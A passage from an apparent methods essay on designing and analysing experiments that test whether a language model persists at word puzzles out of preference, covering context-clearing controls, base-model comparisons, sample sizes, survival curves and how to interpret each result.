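To clear the context, the harness deletes the ten items before the release and leaves a short note, such as "Earlier in this session you wrote ten word puzzles." The model still has a record of the activity but no puzzles to copy. If the gap disappears, the text of the puzzles was probably sustaining it. But an interest could also depend on that text. A person who had forgotten every puzzle they solved that morning might be less keen to do more, because they could no longer think of a variation they wanted to try.

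The model under test may follow a stricter pattern in its puzzles than in its catalogue entries, which would make the puzzles easier to continue. To remove this difference, the harness replaces the model's ten items with ten written by another model, chosen so that the puzzles and the entries are equally regular.

Inserted text may make a model switch activities more often simply because the model is less certain how to continue. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that post-trained models' entropy, a measure of their uncertainty about the next token, was three to four times lower on their own text than on text from another model.

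Some models also notice the insertion. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that went against Claude Opus 4.5's preferences and presented it as the model's own. When asked, the model identified the text as foreign in 9 to 35 per cent of cases, and it never disowned text it had written. Differences in style and leftover formatting helped it tell them apart. Both activities should therefore get inserted text from the same source in the same format, so that any suspicion affects them about equally. The experimenter can then compare the gap in persistence between the activities with the original gap, even if overall persistence falls.

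**One version of the test finishes the activity before release.** The harness tells the model at the start that there will be ten items and releases the model after the tenth, so a habit of finishing what it has started gives it no reason to continue. In the main experiment, that habit could make the model persist more with puzzles than with catalogue entries if it treats the puzzles as a set to complete and each entry as a separate job.

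A further variation makes the habit of completing a set easier to recognise. The harness announces twelve items but releases the model after ten. If the model continues only to complete the set, it should write two more items and then stop, so many sessions should stop at the twelfth item. An interest in puzzles would not explain why they stopped there.

A sound test would vary the wording of the release message, because a model may continue if it guesses that the experimenter would like more puzzles. *Social Priors* (2026), which measures task preferences, varies who benefits from each task. In some versions, a user or somebody else needs the result. In others, nobody will read it, the task serves only the model's own interest, or the model is free to choose. The experimenter can adapt these versions for the release message. If the gap appears only when somebody will use the puzzles, the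 model is probably trying to be useful.

Small changes in a test's wording can affect its results. In a preregistered study, *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin. In some sessions they told it that it could "freely choose" which to write, and in others they told it which to write. The offer of a choice affected how far the model's opinions moved after it wrote the essay. The study was about cognitive dissonance and didn't measure persistence, but it suggests that phrases about freedom can change a model's behaviour without changing its abilities.

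A sound test would include a comparison with the base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no post-training. If the base model shows the same gap, post-training isn't needed to explain it, and puzzles may just be easier to continue for any model that has read enough of them. If the gap appears only after post-training, something in that training produced it, but the gap could reflect either a habit or an interest.

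OLMo-3 suits this comparison because its developers released versions from successive stages of training. Asvin G. and Lindsey used these versions to trace the difference in a model's certainty between its own text and other models' text. The difference was essentially absent in the base version and first appeared after the stage in which the model learns from example replies. An experimenter could use the same versions to look for the stage at which a gap in persistence appears.

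A base model hasn't been taught to follow a release message or use a stop tool, so its overall persistence means little. The experimenter should give every version the session as a plain transcript and compare only the gaps in persistence. This control is unavailable for most leading commercial models, because their developers don't usually offer the base versions.

Reward withdrawal can be an optional further arm. It makes most sense once these controls have shown that there is a gap worth explaining.

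### How many sessions are enough?

The number of sessions depends on the size of the gap that the experimenter wants to detect. To tell 60 per cent from 50 per cent, the usual formula for two proportions gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5] / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

sessions per activity. The 1.96 sets a two-sided threshold of 5 per cent, which means that if there were no real gap, chance would produce a significant result in one experiment out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so the experiment would detect a real gap of this size four times in five. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, or about 390 in round numbers, and the 408 sessions in this design are enough. A gap of 5 points would need about four times as many.

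Showing that a control removes the gap takes more sessions than detecting the gap. If the gap is significant in the main experiment but not after the harness clears the context, the second gap may be only slightly smaller and have just missed the threshold. The experimenter therefore has to test the difference between the two gaps, which involves four groups of sessions and so more chance variation. Detecting a fall from 10 points to zero takes about 780 sessions in each group.

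Testing many versions also makes false alarms more likely. With six independent comparisons and no real gaps, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. The experimenter should name the main comparison in advance and correct the others for multiple testing. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes standard corrections and the sample-size calculation.

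### Sessions that reach the limit

If a model is still writing puzzles when the session ends at the thirtieth free turn, the experimenter knows only that it persisted for at least 30 turns. Statisticians call such a session censored. Recording it as exactly 30 turns makes the average too low, and discarding it lowers the average further because that removes the most persistent sessions.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports an experiment modelled on the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one sweet now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, a model could take a small reward, which ended the session, or wait for a larger one. More than four fifths of the 84,540 sessions reached the end, so they couldn't show how much longer the models would have waited. The models were waiting for a reward, so this isn't evidence of intrinsic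 motivation, but the same statistical methods for handling such sessions apply to free-choice persistence.

The usual tool is a survival curve, which shows the estimated proportion of sessions still on the activity after each turn. The Kaplan–Meier method calculates it as

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ),

where nₖ is the number of sessions still under observation and on the activity just before turn k, and dₖ is the number that leave at that turn. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses the same method to show how long models stay safe in conversations of up to ten turns.

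The method also handles sessions that break off early. Suppose the model leaves the puzzles at the first free turn in 20 of 100 sessions, and a server fault then ends ten others. At the second turn, it leaves in seven of the remaining 70. The estimated share of sessions still on puzzles is then 0.80 × 0.90, or 72 per cent. Counting the broken sessions as departures would give 63 per cent, and leaving them out entirely would give 70. The estimate would be biased if the faults were related to the model's behaviour, for example if long puzzles caused the server to fail.

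Survival curves also show when the sessions separate. Two activities could both have half their sessions left after five turns, one because the model leaves steadily and the other because half the sessions end at once and the rest go on for a long time. Bogdanov and colleagues added a regression that estimates the chance of leaving at each turn among the sessions that have lasted that long. Applied to this design, it would be

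log[h / (1 − h)] = αₜ + β × puzzle,

where h is the chance of leaving at turn t, αₜ allows that chance to change from turn to turn, and "puzzle" is 1 for puzzle sessions and 0 for catalogue sessions. A negative β means that the model is less likely to leave puzzles. If the chance of leaving were constant, 60 and 50 per cent survival after five turns would correspond to leaving rates of 9.7 and 12.9 per cent a turn, and β would be about −0.32.

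### Sessions are not separate subjects

Deci tested 24 different students, but 408 sessions with one model are repeated samples from the same weights. They can show precisely how that model behaves with these prompts, but they provide very little evidence about other models, or even about other puzzles, because one type of puzzle may be unusually easy to continue.

To draw a conclusion about puzzles in general, the experimenter needs many types of puzzle and many types of baseline activity. Sessions of the same type will tend to resemble each other, which reduces the information in each one. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives the standard formula for this loss:

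design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of sessions per type and ρ measures how similar sessions of the same type are, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for identical. With 13 types of puzzle, 30 sessions of each and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.9. The 390 sessions are then worth only about 100 independent ones.

Adding types helps more than adding sessions per type. At 30 sessions per type, the experimenter would need about 1,520 sessions, spread over 51 types, to match 390 independent ones. At five sessions per type, about 550 sessions over 110 types would be enough. Treating sessions of the same type as independent can make results look far more certain than they are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that on some popular tests of language models, the correct margin of error was more than three times the one from the simple formula.

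Pairing each type of puzzle with a catalogue task of the same length and layout recovers some precision, because anything that affects both halves of a pair cancels out. Ready-made power calculations often ignore this pairing, so *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends simulating the planned experiment to find its power. It also warns that a common regression for grouped data can wrongly estimate that sessions of the same type have nothing in common, and then treat them all as independent with no obvious sign of a problem.

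Drawing conclusions about language models in general requires testing many models. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups (here, models) for the usual corrections to work well, and says that with 11 to 20 models, a nominal 5 per cent test gives false positives 8 to 12 per cent of the time. Few experiments could include 50 models, and several versions of Claude would provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. Reporting each model separately and stating how many showed the gap is more realistic.

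### What each result would mean

| Result | Most likely reading | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal persistence at puzzles and catalogue entries | The conversation carries on, or the model has a general habit of continuing | Equal interest in both, or a gap too small to detect |
| The gap vanishes when the harness clears the context | The model was continuing the text in front of it | An interest that depends on the details of earlier puzzles |
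| The gap vanishes when the activity is complete | A habit of finishing, stronger for puzzles | An interest in the set as a whole |
| The gap survives all the controls | A stable preference for puzzles | A taste that belongs to the trained persona |
| The model stops immediately after either activity | It treats the release as the end of the job | No interest in either activity, or a stop option that is too prominent |

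Immediate stopping is easy to misread as a lack of interest. Post-training teaches a model to end its reply once it has done what the user wanted, so it may treat a message saying that no tasks remain as a cue to stop. A person who likes puzzles might also leave when the experimenter says the session is over.

Even among people, low persistence doesn't always mean low interest. *Diminished neural responses predict enhanced intrinsic motivation and sensitivity to external incentive* reports an on-screen experiment with word problems in which participants who mostly did something else in the free period rated the problems as no less interesting or enjoyable than those who kept working. People who stopped may have liked the problems but wanted to read the news.

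The stop option can also affect the result. Ensign and colleagues found that the method a model was given for leaving changed both how often it left and which prompts it left. If most sessions end immediately, the experimenter can rerun the test with only the three activities and no stop tool. A gap in favour of puzzles would then show a preference that early stopping had hidden. It would be weaker evidence than a gap with the stop tool available, because the model would have to do something.

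Asking the model why it stopped is unlikely to establish the cause. In the marshmallow experiment, models playing a child mostly attributed taking the early reward to impulse or craving (54 per cent), while models playing an older person mostly cited costs and benefits (64 per cent). Near the end of the session, about 20 per cent of the explanations cited fatigue, although a model with fixed weights has no muscles or attention to tire. The explanations fit the role and the situation so well that they are poor evidence of the cause.

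A gap that remains after all the controls would be much more interesting, because the model would be choosing puzzles over other activities with no instruction to continue, no unfinished set and no earlier puzzles to copy. If this held across many types of puzzle and several wordings, it would be reasonable to say that the model has a stable preference for puzzles, in Wang and colleagues' sense of a disposition to choose one thing over another. They define preference this way so that they can study it without deciding whether models feel pleasure.

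The experimenter could then measure how strong the preference is by making the model give something up to do puzzles. Tagliabue and Dung did this by charging their models imaginary coins to enter the rooms. Claude Opus 4 still read the most letters in the room on its favourite topics, an average of 6.0 per session, although entering it cost ten times as much as entering the cheapest room, where it read 4.0. Sonnet 4 had strongly favoured the favourite-topics room when it was free, but with the charge it read about as many letters there (3.8) as in the cheapest room (3.6). The comparison is rough, because both models handled the coins badly and nobody had told them what the coins were for.

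Self-reports could add evidence if the experimenter collected them in separate sessions, where the model had no record of its own behaviour. Nahum and colleagues did this with pairs of tasks, offering each pair twice. When a model chose the same task both times, it had rated that task an average of 12 points higher for motivation, on a 100-point scale, than the one it turned down. If ratings of puzzles and catalogue entries predicted persistence in the same way, the preference would look more coherent. But the researchers say such ratings don't imply any inner experience, and the same training could produce both the ratings and the choices.

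A gap that remains after all five controls therefore wouldn't show that the model enjoys puzzles. The word-problem experiment suggests that this inference is unsafe even for people, who can certainly enjoy things. The controls also don't rule out the persona explanation, that the model chooses puzzles because they suit its trained character. Such a preference could be stable, persist despite moderate disincentives and appear in the model's reports, whether or not the model enjoys anything.
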